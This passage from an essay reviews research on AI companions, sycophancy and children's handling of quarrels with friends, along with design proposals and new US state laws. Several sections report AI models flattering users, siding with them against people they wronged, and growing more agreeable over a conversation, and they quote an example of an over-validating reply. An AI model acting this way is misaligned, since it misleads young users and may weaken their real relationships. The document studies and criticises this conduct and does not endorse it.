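The effects may also be smaller in teenagers. Teenagers often quarrel with someone they will see at school the next morning, who can give the other side of the story before they fully accept the chatbot's version. Many teenagers also regard AI companions as tools. Cheng and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the effect of agreement varied with age among adults, although this is weak evidence about people younger than the participants.

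The measures used in these experiments may carry over to children and teenagers less well than the effects. Nearly all the outcomes are self-reported, and the repair questions asked what participants *should* do. Young children's answers to such questions can be a poor guide to how they behave, as in the sticker experiment at the Boston museum. Knowing that adults approve of apologies might also lead a teenager to say she should apologise.

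Even if the effects were the same size in adolescents, it isn't clear how they would accumulate over time. Being half a point less willing to repair one quarrel could mean apologizing a day late or losing a friend. The three-week study found a small difference in satisfaction, but it did not measure whether people became worse at handling disagreements, which is the outcome the argument about moral development depends on.

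In the closest experiment with adolescents, Kim and colleagues showed 11- to 15-year-olds a caring chatbot and a plainer one. Boys rated the caring one as more trustworthy, human-like and emotionally close than girls did, while age made no difference to how human it seemed. But the researchers didn't ask what the adolescents would do in their own quarrels.

The closest parallel for younger children is Li and Tomasello's experiment with the hedgehog puppet. Its result is consistent with that of the Science study but is open to a similar doubt, because the puppet that disagreed also suggested a better answer.

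No published experiment seems to have had adolescents discuss a real quarrel with either an agreeable AI or a less agreeable one, and then measured whether they repaired the friendship. Researchers could run one with teenagers who had recently fallen out with a friend, include a group that had no chat, and ask the friend a week later whether either of them had apologised. They would have to be more careful than with adults. Instructing an AI to treat everything the user did as morally unacceptable is hard to justify when the user is 13 and already upset, so a neutral AI that asks about the friend's side would be a more suitable comparison.

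## Whether a machine can stand in for a peer

The fifth premise is that nothing else in a young person's life makes up for the quarrels she misses out on. But siblings, parents and classmates might, and so might the companion itself if it could act enough like a friend.

### What a friend brings to a quarrel

When the 12-year-old repeats her friend's secret, five things about the friend shape what happens next. The friend has interests that gossip can harm, she is the girl's equal, she can end the friendship, she remembers what happened, and she knows the same people the girl does.

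Memory is the easiest of these for a companion to have. Many apps already store past chats, and children care what a chatbot remembers. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026), a review of 35 studies, describes children who tested a chatbot's loyalty by checking whether it remembered earlier details, and who became frustrated when it forgot what they had shared. But a child can often erase the chatbot's memory of a chat by deleting it.

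A companion could also share friends with a child, for instance by joining her class's group chat. Everyone involved in a quarrel would then have confided in it, and few parents would want it to take sides.

An AI companion can only simulate the power to leave. A developer could make it end the conversation when a user is cruel, but the companion would lose nothing by leaving, and the girl could open another app. Children seem to notice that existing assistants never leave. *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings* (2023) cites research by Janik Festerling and Iram Siraj in which children took an assistant's constant responsiveness as a sign that it wasn't human. The children thought that people have a right to stay silent or ignore each other.

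An AI companion also only simulates equal standing with a child. It can talk like a classmate, but in one sense it belongs to the child, and it is also a tool that adults control. The child's parents can cancel it, and the company that runs it decides how it behaves.

A companion seems to have no interests that someone can harm. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could ever have such interests, but nobody has shown that today's companions do.

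### The argument from being wronged

If a companion has no interests, a child can't wrong it. Some people would conclude that she can't learn obligation from it either:

1. To understand obligation, a child has to grasp that someone else has a claim on her.
2. She grasps this by violating such a claim and having to answer to the person she has wronged.
3. A companion has no interests, so it has no claims on anyone.
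4. A child therefore can't learn obligation from a companion.

Suppose a companion tells the girl that it is afraid of being switched off, and she repeats this to her class for a laugh. The companion could reply, in her friend's exact words, that it wasn't hers to tell. But nobody has been hurt, and if she realises this, she has little reason to take the reply seriously. Otherwise, she may feel guilty and apologise for a harm that never happened.

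The second possibility exposes a gap in the argument. Whether a child learns from believing she has wronged a companion depends on the child, even if the companion can't be wronged. Trainee pilots learn to land in simulators, where nobody can die. A girl who believed she had hurt a companion might feel guilty, apologize, wait anxiously to be forgiven, and treat her human friends better afterwards. A defender of the argument would have to show that children don't see machines as possible victims, or that the lesson disappears once they learn that the machine can't be hurt.

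### Robovie in the closet

*Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) provides the best-known evidence on whether children see machines as victims. The researchers recruited 90 children through the University of Washington, 30 each at ages 9, 12 and 15. Each child spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot, which showed them an aquarium, asked for a hug and played "I Spy". During Robovie's turn to guess, an experimenter interrupted and ordered it into a closet. Robovie protested that this wasn't fair, its feelings were hurt and it was scared of the dark. The experimenter answered that it was just a robot and led it away by the arm.

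A hidden operator was controlling Robovie throughout, though 81% of the children rejected that idea when an interviewer suggested it. The interviews lasted 50 minutes and produced these answers:

| What children said | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It was not all right to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% | 54% |
| It was not all right to stop Robovie's turn | 70% | 93% | 57% | 73% |
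| They agreed with Robovie that stopping its turn was unfair | 90% | 100% | 73% | 88% |
| Robovie could be their friend | 83% | 87% | 60% | 77% |
| A person cannot own Robovie | 13% | 20% | 10% | 14% |

For comparison, 98% said that it would be wrong to put a person in the closet, and every child thought it would be fine to put a broom there. Kahn and colleagues also applied a stricter test, which children passed only if they said that the treatment was wrong, that it would still be wrong in a country where everyone did it, and that the reason was fairness or someone's welfare. For Robovie, 31% passed, compared with 74% for a person.

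Many children of the ages Piaget studied can therefore see a machine as a victim, and they can also be tactful towards one. Robovie, by design, got the colour of each child's shoes wrong, and 58% of the children didn't correct it. Over a third of those said they had been polite or found the situation awkward, including one who didn't want to "embarrass him".

In the Robovie study, an adult mistreated the robot while the child watched, so the study doesn't show how children feel after wronging a robot themselves. While the experimenter was removing Robovie, 1% of the children spoke up for it briefly and 3% at more length. They may have been reluctant to contradict an adult in a laboratory, and the study doesn't show how many would have defended a person. Most children who thought Robovie could be their friend also thought that someone could own it, which makes such a friendship a questionable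 way to learn to deal with equals.

### Concern that fades with age

Younger children are more likely than older ones to think that a machine can suffer. In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom ran three experiments with 415 children and one with 156 adults. In the first, children aged 4 to 13 heard about a boy who pushed someone over or called them a mean name. On a scale from 0 to 3, they rated the harm at 2.8 if the victim was another boy, 2.4 if it was a robot and 2.0 if it was a toy bear. Adults rated the same harms at 2.3, 0.8 and 0.9. In a later experiment with 5- to 10-year-olds, the older children were less likely to think that robots could feel fear or hunger, and more accepting of mistreating them.

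The last experiment gave 151 children four tokens, which they could exchange for a prize or share with a boy, a robot, a bear or a rock. The children didn't give the robot reliably less than the boy, though older children were less generous to the robot. But some children gave tokens to the rock, and every child chose in front of an experimenter, so the sharing may partly reflect a wish to look generous. Reinecke and colleagues also caution that children may judge chatbots differently from a human-shaped robot.

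Children think even household appliances should be treated with some care. In *The minds of machines*, Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023) asked 127 children aged 4 to 11 about the voice assistant Alexa, a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner and a small humanoid robot called Nao. The children thought it was not okay to hit or yell at them, with average ratings just under 2 out of 3 for each. Yet they rated the Roomba's capacity for experiences such as pain and fear at only 0.35 out of 3, so they may have been thinking of property or good manners. In an article from Duke University, one 10-year-old said that yelling might break the microphone sensors, and another said that the robot would "actually feel really sad".

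More than half of the children thought the machines could choose to go against harmless instructions in their programming, but the odds of saying so fell by about 37% with each year of age. A friend's forgiveness after a quarrel means something partly because she could have withheld it, so an older child who thinks a companion has no choice has less reason to value its forgiveness.

In eight of the 35 studies that Jayathilake and Ma reviewed, children knew that a chatbot was a program but still treated it as a social being. A child might explain that people had programmed the chatbot, then ask whether it was happy. The review also reports that children say "please" and "thank you" to chatbots but sometimes abuse them. It claims that only adolescents do this deliberately, but the support is weak because the evidence for deliberate abuse comes from a single study of 13- to 17-year-olds, which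 used Reddit posts and interviews. Most of the 35 studies were short, and most tested educational tools.

A lesson that depends on believing a machine can suffer is therefore likely to work best with younger children. Teenagers confide in AI more often, but they are more likely to know that they haven't hurt anyone.

### Dolls and imaginary friends

Perhaps children don't need to believe that a machine can be wronged to learn about other people from it. They comfort teddy bears and cry over characters in books, and they seem to learn from both, even though a teddy bear can't be wronged. *Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development* (2022) cites research in which 65% of children had had an imaginary companion by the age of 7. These children tend to be better at reasoning about what others think and feel, though socially skilled children may be more likely to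 invent a friend in the first place.

The best reply is that the child supplies the doll's side of the story. A girl who makes her bear cry because the other toys have left it out has to work out that being left out hurts, probably by remembering when it happened to her. She is extending to toys an idea of wrong that she learned from people. With an AI companion, software supplies the other side, so she has less to work out. A novel also supplies the other side, but it doesn't change its characters to make each reader feel better about herself, as a companion's software can.

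Children may also believe that a robot has feelings when they would only pretend that a doll does. Severson and Carlson (2010) asked whether children who attribute feelings to robots are only pretending. In a later experiment that Kahn and colleagues describe, Severson asked 7- and 10-year-olds directly. Their answers showed that they were pretending about a stuffed dog's feelings, but not about a robot dinosaur's. A child who isn't pretending might conclude from a companion's behaviour that other people's hurt feelings also last only a few seconds.

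This reply supports a weaker conclusion than the argument from being wronged does. Companions might let children practise caring about feelings, but they are a poor way for children to first learn that other people have claims. By the time they can type, most children have already learned this from people.

### Aristotle's three kinds of friendship

*Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development* goes further and argues that robots could help children become good people. Aristotle distinguished friendships based on usefulness, pleasure and virtue. In a virtue friendship, two good people each want what is good for the other, for the other's own sake. A robot can't be this kind of friend because it isn't a moral agent, so it can't deserve praise or blame.

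On Aristotle's view, though, children can't have virtue friendships with anyone, because they can't yet act from reasoned choice. Their friendships rest on pleasure or usefulness but still help to form their characters. The paper concludes that a robot could also help, much as a teddy bear does, by giving a child something to be kind to while kindness is becoming a habit. The child would be practising kindness, whereas an adult who was kind to a robot for the robot's sake would be mistaken about what kindness is for.

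The paper sets four conditions: the robot shouldn't behave as if it returned the child's affection, it should tell her what it can and can't do, companies shouldn't sell it as a substitute for friends, and parents and manufacturers should be held responsible for any harm. Companions that claim to have feelings already come close to breaking the first condition.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor has objected that people acquire moral skills through repeated practice, including failures, and that robot companions could leave them with too little practice. The paper replies that playing at friendship with a robot might add to human friendships instead of replacing them, but acknowledges that there is a lack of long-term studies to support this. Its case is also weaker for a 15-year-old, who is much closer than a small child to an adult's capacity for choice.

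Even if the argument succeeds, the child is practising goodwill, Aristotle's term for kindly feeling that the other side doesn't return. Goodwill might make the 12-year-old feel sorry for her friend, but she would still have to find out what amends her friend would accept.

### Whether rudeness carries over

Companions might also teach children to be domineering. Kahn and colleagues imagine an 8-year-old who orders a robot to fetch him water, then to play cards, then to play whatever he wants next. They worry that a robot that always obeyed would get him used to being a master and deprive him of the "tug and tussle" of playing with other children. But they are also uneasy about a robot that objects, as Robovie did, because such a robot claims a moral standing it doesn't have.

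The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that kicking a robot dog shows a cruel character even though the dog feels nothing. He doesn't think kindness to a robot shows a good character, because a wise person would know that it helps nobody. Participants in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) often made a similar judgement about cruelty, taking abuse of a robot as a sign of the abuser's character and of how they might treat people. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 201 people videos of robot abuse and found that their moral concern depended on how human-like the robot was. Neither study tested whether mistreating robots makes people crueller.

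Experiments are needed to find out whether a child who is rude to a machine becomes ruder to people. Sparrow's asymmetry doesn't settle the question, because a habit of saying "please" to a chatbot might carry over just as easily as a habit of shouting at one. Kahn and colleagues doubted that people could mistreat robots without it affecting how they treat each other, but psychologists still dispute the research they relied on, which was about violent television and video games. Children might equally be rude to machines but not to people, just as football fans who shout at a referee on television rarely shout at the one at their child's match.

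Jayathilake and Ma say that no current study addresses whether harming chatbots without consequences affects moral development in human relationships. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning each child a companion that either tolerates rudeness or objects to it. Teachers who didn't know which companion each child had could then rate how the children treated their classmates.

### Siblings, parents and teammates

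When a child misses out on quarrels with peers, other people can make up for the loss better than an AI companion can. A brother can be hurt and a mother can explain why he is hurt, though neither is likely to end the relationship, as a peer might.

Teammates are more like friends because they are roughly equal, have to keep cooperating after an argument, and can stop passing to a girl who blames them for every goal they concede. At school she also meets classmates she didn't choose, who have no particular reason to take her side. Schools can also hold guided discussions like those that improved written moral reasoning in Gasser and colleagues' Swiss trial.

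None of these people can do everything a close friend does, but most children have plenty of quarrels with them. The fifth premise is therefore doubtful for most children, although nobody seems to have tested whether quarrels with siblings or teammates make up for those that children miss because of AI. The premise is more plausible if AI companions replace these people too, as when a girl tells a chatbot instead of her mother about a quarrel.

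### Young people without friendly peers

The fifth premise is most likely to be true of young people who have no friends, no siblings and few adults they trust, but they also have few quarrels for a companion to replace. Sociable children have quarrels that a companion could replace, but also plenty of people to make up the loss. The whole argument best fits children in between, such as an only child with one close friend and parents who work in the evenings.

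For a bullied teenager, more time with peers may mean more bullying. If he would otherwise spend the evening alone, rereading cruel messages, a companion could give him some relief. It could also make things worse by agreeing that everyone in his class is against him, which might lead him to avoid a classmate who would have sat with him at lunch. If he tells only the companion, his teachers may not find out. Jayathilake and Ma cite an earlier review that found chatbots too predictable and inaccurate to intervene effectively in complex cases of bullying. They recommend that chatbots steer children who need company towards people, and give the example of ChaCha, which encourages children to share their experiences with their parents.

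An isolated teenager who isn't being bullied may get some practice putting feelings into words with an AI companion. But he can't find out from it whether anyone at school would like him, and each comfortable evening with it may make it easier to put off finding out. He needs a way to meet people at least as much as he needs someone to argue with.

Most of the evidence on autistic children concerns robots. *Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development* cites one study in which autistic children interacted more with a robot than with a person, and others in which robots helped them learn some social rules. Researchers suspect that autistic children find robots less stressful because robots are more predictable, though some of the children may just have been excited by a new machine. That predictability could limit what they learn, because classmates are much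 less predictable. Adults also decide what a therapy robot teaches, whereas users largely direct their conversations with a companion app.

At least two of the studies in Jayathilake and Ma's review involved autistic children. One tested a tool that suggests words so that children who speak very little can communicate with their parents, which means the child is talking to a person through the tool.

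An autistic teenager may lack friends mainly for reasons other than poor social skills. Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, has argued that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other. If he is right, a teenager whom classmates find odd might get on well at a club with other autistic teenagers, and have ordinary quarrels there. A companion that helped him find the club and get through the awkward first visit could give him more chances to learn from peers.

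## Designing companions that disagree or prepare users for real conflict

Developers could build companions that encourage young people to turn to each other, or that disagree with users more than companions usually do. Researchers have tested some of these proposals on AI models and a few on children, but they have rarely checked how a child handled a later quarrel.

### Training a model to consider the friend

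Warning labels barely reduce the influence of an agreeable AI, so developers probably have to change the replies themselves. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue that models flatter users partly because training rewards pleasing the user but not consideration for anyone else. In their method, a copy of the model lists the people a situation affects and picks the three most relevant. In the case of the repeated secret, these might be the friend, the girl who heard it and a classmate. The model then writes ten replies, and the copy judges whether the user and each of these people could accept the stance each reply takes. Training favours replies that everyone accepts over those that someone would veto.

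In tests, small models went from siding with 75% of the Reddit posters whom the community had blamed to siding with 34%, and from clearing both parties in 63% of conflicts to doing so in 27%. The researchers trained and tested the models on the same kinds of post, so these large improvements might not carry over to long chats with a companion. The main model they trained also blamed more of the posters whom the community had cleared, and a child whose friend bullies her would be harmed more by that mistake than by undue agreement.

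As a side effect, some models answered as if they were the injured party and described their own hurt feelings, until the researchers added another round of training to stop it. The simulated friend is also only a guess at the real one. It might object that the secret wasn't the girl's to tell, but it can't reflect the fact that two people have already asked the real friend about it in front of everyone.

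### Asking for the other side

A simpler proposal is for the companion to ask the user what the other person would say before it gives advice, much as Hoffman wanted parents to do. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) similarly suggests explaining the case for both "yes" and "no" when users ask whether they were in the wrong.

With the newest models, such questions may be more useful for getting missing facts than for preventing flattery. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) gave models the same conflicts in the poster's own words and as neutral third-person accounts. Three leading models assigned the poster about as much blame either way. But the neutral accounts retold only the poster's story, so they still lacked any facts the poster had left out.

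The companion should probably ask questions early in a conversation. In tests of romantic advice, *Sweet Talkers* (2026) found that models became more likely to accept users' premises and endorse their moral stance as a conversation went on, though Gemini 3 Flash changed much less than GPT-5 Mini.

Suppose the 12-year-old types that her best friend has ignored her all week just because she told one person something. A validating companion might reply:

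> That sounds so painful, and it makes sense that you're upset. You only told one person and you didn't mean any harm. A real friend would give you the chance to explain. I'm always here if you want to talk.

A companion that raised her friend's view without scolding her might reply:

> A week of being ignored is horrible. I've only heard your side, though. Do you know what it's been like for her since it got out? If people have been asking her about it, telling "only one person" might not feel small to her. You could ask her about that tomorrow, before you explain why you did it.

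The second reply is also sympathetic, and it doesn't call the girl a bad friend. In it, the companion says how little it knows and gives her something to find out at school, though she could still ignore it.

*Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) describes a similar exercise from a two-day workshop of child-development experts and AI companies. The participants compared two replies to a teenager who had fought with a jealous best friend. Both gave the same advice about talking calmly, but in one the AI also claimed to have been through jealousy "at your age" and asked the teenager to report back so that they could plan the next message. The participants thought this version was riskier, even though its advice was sound. Yet the AI doesn't ask why the friend might be jealous in either reply, and in both it suggests telling her not to control whom the teenager talks to.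 It therefore accepts the teenager's side of the story even when it doesn't pretend to be a friend.

It isn't clear how much the questions help, because Cheng and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of raising the other person's perspective from the effect of telling people they were in the wrong.

### Disagreeing tactfully

A companion could also tell users when it disagrees with them. Whether they listen may depend on the wording. Psychologists use the term "conversational receptiveness" for language that shows a willingness to engage with an opposing view, even when the speaker disagrees with it completely. Speakers can show this willingness by, for example, acknowledging the other view, hedging, and pointing out areas of agreement.

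Isley and colleagues showed 200 adults pairs of replies telling Reddit posters that they were in the wrong. Each pair contained an original reply, written by a person or an AI, and an AI's more receptive rewrite. Participants rated the rewrites of human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale, and thought the poster would be more likely to listen to them. Rewriting AI replies made little difference (0.13 points), probably because they were already fairly receptive. The preference held among participants who agreed that the poster was wrong, so it wasn't just sympathy for the poster. But participants were judging advice to a stranger, and someone who has just hurt a friend may be less open to even tactful criticism.

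Telling a model to be more receptive isn't enough, because the instruction can also bias its judgement. In tests, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash both became more inclined to side with the user when instructed this way. This hardly happened when each model first wrote its answer and then reworded it without changing the judgement.

The same study casts doubt on some measures of sycophancy. Receptive rewrites of human comments kept the original verdict in 98% of cases, yet scored as much more sycophantic on measures such as validation and indirectness. Some of the high rates in earlier tests may therefore reflect tact. The share of conflicts in which a model clears both sides doesn't have this problem, so it is a better target for developers.

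### Endings, memory and the friend at school

If models grow more agreeable as a conversation continues, shorter conversations should help. A companion could close the subject once the girl has decided what to say to her friend, instead of asking another question. Workshop participants in Neugnot-Cerioli's synthesis agreed that AI systems shouldn't use language that discourages under-18s from leaving, but they didn't settle how long a conversation should last.

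Limiting memory might reduce flattery too, because what a model remembers about a user can make it more agreeable. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* proposes letting users control how far a model adapts to them. However, a companion that forgets everything can't tell a girl that this is the third friend she has fallen out with over a secret. It may be better for a companion to remember events and promises than to learn which opinions please her.

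Prompting the girl to speak to her friend addresses displacement most directly, because that conversation is what she stands to lose. Such prompts are also easy to add, but Cheng and colleagues' experiment on real quarrels provides no evidence about them, because its instructions ruled them out unless the user asked. A prompt could also do harm if the "friend" is a bully, in which case the companion should direct the child to an adult.

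Saha and colleagues found studies proposing natural stopping points, limits on companions' invented life stories, and encouragement to reconnect with people. None tested these measures for long enough to show whether they reduce attachment or dependence. Saha and colleagues also warn that abrupt restrictions may drive young people to other apps.

### A practice quarrel on WhatsApp

Rehearsal means practising a difficult conversation with an AI before having it with a person. In *Lilo*, Elbaum, Malik and colleagues (2026) tested this with 28 Israeli children aged 9 to 11 in individual Zoom sessions. Each child joined a simulated WhatsApp-style group chat in which a boy called Sagi was refusing to invite his good friend Reut to his birthday party because it was for boys only. AI played Sagi, Reut and a mentor called Lilo.

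The mentor gave feedback with a traffic light. It used red to tell the child to stop and look again at a message, yellow to ask them to consider another point of view, and green to praise a constructive reply. Sagi started out very stubborn. After every two or three constructive messages in a row, the system made the characters a little more willing to compromise.

Children sent ten messages each on average, and sessions lasted about 18 minutes. Their rating of their ability to cope with someone being unpleasant to them on WhatsApp rose from 4.9 out of 7 before the session to 5.8 afterwards. Their confidence about responding when another child was the target rose from 4.6 to 5.4. They didn't find it clearly easier to recognise unpleasant behaviour, and they said they would use largely the same strategies as before.

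The study had no control group, so an hour of thinking about quarrels without the AI might have had the same effect. An experimenter also read the questions aloud and wrote down the answers, which may have encouraged children to report an improvement. Elbaum and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Nearly all the children had a parent with a university degree, and every child practised the same quarrel, and only once.

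In interviews, most of the children said that Sagi and Reut sounded like real children. But one girl noticed that neither character remarked on her use of the word "empathetic" in the chat, as her friends would have. A boy found the characters too stubborn, because he can usually persuade his real friends.

Children liked that the practice was safe. One girl said that classmates can hold a bad message against you for a week, but "with an AI, people won't judge you, no matter what you write". This lets children experiment, but it also removes the last step of a useful quarrel, when the friendship might end. Lilo also withheld insults from the other characters. If a child typed "You're so annoying, everyone thinks so", the app marked the message in red and the mentor stepped in, but Sagi and Reut never saw it, so the child learned that the message was hurtful without seeing them react.

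The children were also mediating someone else's argument. The 12-year-old would need to practise being at fault, with a friend who might not accept her first apology.

Some children wanted Lilo to help with real arguments as they happened, and two asked for more direct help, such as ready-made messages. Elbaum and colleagues advise keeping practice separate from live advice, because a bad suggestion could do damage in a real quarrel. They cite an experiment in which high school students who had practised maths with an AI that gave finished solutions later scored lower than students who had never used one. An AI that gave hints didn't have this effect. Children who copy an apology written by an AI may likewise not get better at writing their own.

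### Robots that fall out with each other

Many American schools train pupils in peer mediation, or helping classmates settle disputes. In *Exploring Socially Assistive Peer Mediation Robots for Teaching Conflict Resolution*, Shrestha, Dukkipati and colleagues (2026) tried to give pupils practice using two small crocheted robots, Nova and Dali. The robots acted out a dispute, and a pupil read the mediator's part from a screen, sometimes choosing among three ways to complete a line. Other pupils did the same activity with only voices and pictures on the screen.

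The analysis covers 12 pupils aged 9 to 11, six in each group. All 12 commented favourably on the activity, and one wrote that it taught them to help others "instead of watching them fight". But average scores on a five-question quiz about mediation rose by only 0.2 in both groups, so the quiz gives almost no evidence that they learned anything.

Pupils who used the robots rated their own behaviour half a point lower afterwards on a four-point scale, while the others' ratings barely changed. The difference just missed statistical significance. The robot group had also started with higher ratings, so some of the fall may be chance high scores returning to normal. Some pupils read slowly and some had to take part during break, which probably made the exercise less effective. The script was more realistic than many lessons about conflict in one respect, because in one line the correct answer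 was for Nova and Dali to stop being friends and move on.

### Whether practice carries over

Neither study of children measured what happened in their own quarrels. The best evidence that practice carries over comes from adults. In 2024, Omar Shaikh and colleagues tested Rehearsal, a system in which people argue with a simulated opponent while the software suggests strategies and gives feedback. Forty adults either practised with it or studied written material on the same theory, and then had a conflict with a person working for the researchers. Those who had practised used about twice as many cooperative strategies as those who had studied the material. The study measured conduct, which is rare in this field, but the conflict was staged and did not put a friendship at risk.

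Inna Lin and colleagues tested a similar system called IMBUE, which coaches adults through difficult conversations. Elbaum and colleagues report that in this randomised trial, improvements in skill carried over to new situations but improvements in confidence did not. The main improvement in the Lilo study was in confidence.

Adults have also had years of real quarrels, so practice may remind them of what they already partly know. A child might learn more from it, or learn only how to handle Sagi. To find out, researchers could have half the pupils in each class practise varied conflicts for a term, then ask classmates who didn't know which pupils had practised how recent arguments had gone. Researchers could use the same approach to compare AI-led discussions of moral dilemmas with teacher-led ones like those in Gasser and colleagues' trial.

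### What companies have done for minors

Companies have mostly restricted minors' access to companions instead of changing how companions handle quarrels. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, with a daily limit of two hours until then. It then offered teenagers "Stories", in which their choices steer a plot involving its characters. Teenagers can't easily confide in a story of this kind, so it removes the chance of getting advice about a friend, whether good or bad.

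OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can block use at certain hours and switch off memory, and OpenAI may notify them if it detects signs of serious distress. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to its published rules for its models' behavior. One principle is to encourage offline relationships and other real-world support. The next month, OpenAI began estimating users' ages to apply teenage settings to accounts that seemed to belong to minors.

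Meta said in October 2025 that it would let parents turn off their teenagers' private chats with its AI characters. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters while it built a new version. Its general assistant remained available to them.

OpenAI's controls therefore allow two of the design proposals, stopping points and limited memory, but only if a parent uses them. Its principle about offline relationships comes closest to a prompt to speak to the friend. Researchers could test whether ChatGPT gives such a prompt when a 13-year-old complains about her friend, using the methods they use to measure sycophancy. Many young people confide in a general assistant, and access to characters matters less for them.

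### How few safeguards researchers have evaluated

Saha and colleagues' October 2026 review of 100 studies found that safeguards for young people have had little testing. It identifies 52 safeguards against all kinds of AI risk, from privacy to dependence. Researchers had evaluated 13 of them, and 24 were only proposals. The review also counts 80 links between a safeguard and a risk it might reduce, but evaluations supported only 14 of these links.

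Even these evaluations often measured technical performance, such as a filter's accuracy, rather than whether children were better off. Several studies reported that young people find ways around safeguards, but none tested a safeguard after they had had time to do so. The review covers computing and security conferences, so it leaves out most clinical research and companies' private tests. But a company that wants its companion to raise the friend's side of a conflict will find very little published evidence on how to do it.

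### Would users leave?

Adults tend to prefer agreeable AI, so a company might lose users if its companion disagreed with them. The findings on receptiveness suggest that tact would reduce the loss. Children in the Lilo study averaged 6.5 out of 7 when asked if they wanted the option to use it, even though Sagi argued with them and the mentor corrected them. But one boy found the corrections annoying, and ratings after 20 minutes with a new app don't show whether children would choose it over a more flattering one on a bad evening.

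The effect of a companion that disagrees depends on where users go when it irritates them. If the girl closes the app and messages her friend, the companion has worked as intended, even though the company loses usage. If she opens a more agreeable app instead, she is no better off and the company has lost a customer. A company acting alone therefore has a reason to keep its companion agreeable, which is an argument for legal duties that apply to its competitors as well.

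### Who decides when to disagree

A harder objection is that by choosing when its companion disagrees, a company gives moral instruction to other people's children. Parents differ over how much loyalty a friend deserves or when a child should apologise, and few chose an AI company to decide. Piaget would add that a child who apologises because a companion told her to is only obeying another authority.

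But agreeable companions give moral instruction too. Telling the girl she did nothing wrong is a judgment about what friends owe each other. Staying neutral doesn't avoid the problem. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained a model to take no position, and when a user admitted cheating on a girlfriend, it replied that the user's feelings were valid and said nothing about the cheating, which many people would take as approval.

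The objection is stronger against companions that give verdicts than against those that ask questions. When Reddit's top comment and an AI model both blamed the poster, participants in the study by Isley and colleagues still judged that the poster was not in the wrong 27% of the time. A companion that confidently told users they were at fault would often be taking sides on something people reasonably dispute. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated friends and relatives may reproduce a model's cultural biases, and that Reddit users don't represent everyone's norms.

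Asking how the friend might see things commits a company only to the idea that the friend's view matters. Most parents would accept that, and it leaves the girl to decide what she owes her friend. Companies could make such questions the default and publish the rules for when a companion goes further. The default would need exceptions. A child who says an adult is hurting her needs help from someone she can trust, and shouldn't be asked to imagine how the adult feels.

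## Laws on AI companions for minors

Twelve American states had laws on companion chatbots by 1 September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Two of them, California and New York, have since added much stricter laws. Lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers prompted much of this legislation, so it concentrates on self-harm and sexual content.

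Some politicians also worried about children's development. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a paper warning that "frictionless interactions that demand no reciprocity or negotiation" may give young people unrealistic expectations. The public radio station WSHU (2025) reported New York governor Kathy Hochul's concern that young people who turn to AI for friendship risk "poor social development". But the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) acknowledged that the full effects of children turning to AI instead of people are unknown.

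### New York's twelve banned features

Governor Hochul signed New York's S9051 on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, she signed the second amended version, print B. The wording could still change, because the governor and legislature can revise a signed law through a follow-up bill (MultiState, *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*).

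Print B, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), lists twelve "unsafe" features that companies may offer only to users they have confirmed are adults. Five of them matter most here. A chatbot may not:

- flatter a minor or be sycophantic;
- state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the minor, or is an authority figure;
- present anything as its own personal opinion, or make emotional appeals;
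- raise the minor's emotions unprompted, beyond answering what the minor wrote;
- use personal information that the minor gave it more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session.

The law covers almost any generative AI system that holds a conversation, so it applies to ChatGPT as well as Replika. This broad scope fits the evidence that many young people confide in general assistants. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

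The first version of the bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), differed in ways that matter for quarrels. It barred chatbots from flattering users only when they put flattery above the user's safety, but it also barred them from calling themselves "I" or "me". It listed encouraging substantial physical harm to others as an unsafe feature, but print B does not. None of the twelve features in the signed law concerns how a companion talks about anyone except the user and itself.

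### California's limits and defaults

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. Companies that let children use companions must by default limit each child to one hour per session and two hours a day. They must also turn off push notifications and the companion's memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings, though users aged 16 or 17 can return to a stored conversation if the company doesn't use it to build a lasting profile of them.

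Companies must also take "reasonable measures" to stop a companion from doing certain things, including:

- using excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context;
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support;
- claiming to have emotions, or to understand the child because of a special relationship;
- discouraging breaks;
- encouraging the child to cause severe emotional harm to others.

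A single flattering reply might break New York's law but doesn't necessarily break this one, because a company can show that it took reasonable measures to prevent it. The table compares the two laws and shows which premises of the argument each rule affects.

| Subject | New York | California | Premise affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Bans it | Requires measures against disproportionate praise | 2: companions lack instructive disagreement |
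| The companion's opinions | Bans them | No rule | 2, possibly for the worse |
| Claims of feelings or a relationship | Bans them | Requires measures against claims of emotion, romance or special understanding | 3: young people confide in companions; 4: they come to expect too much of people |
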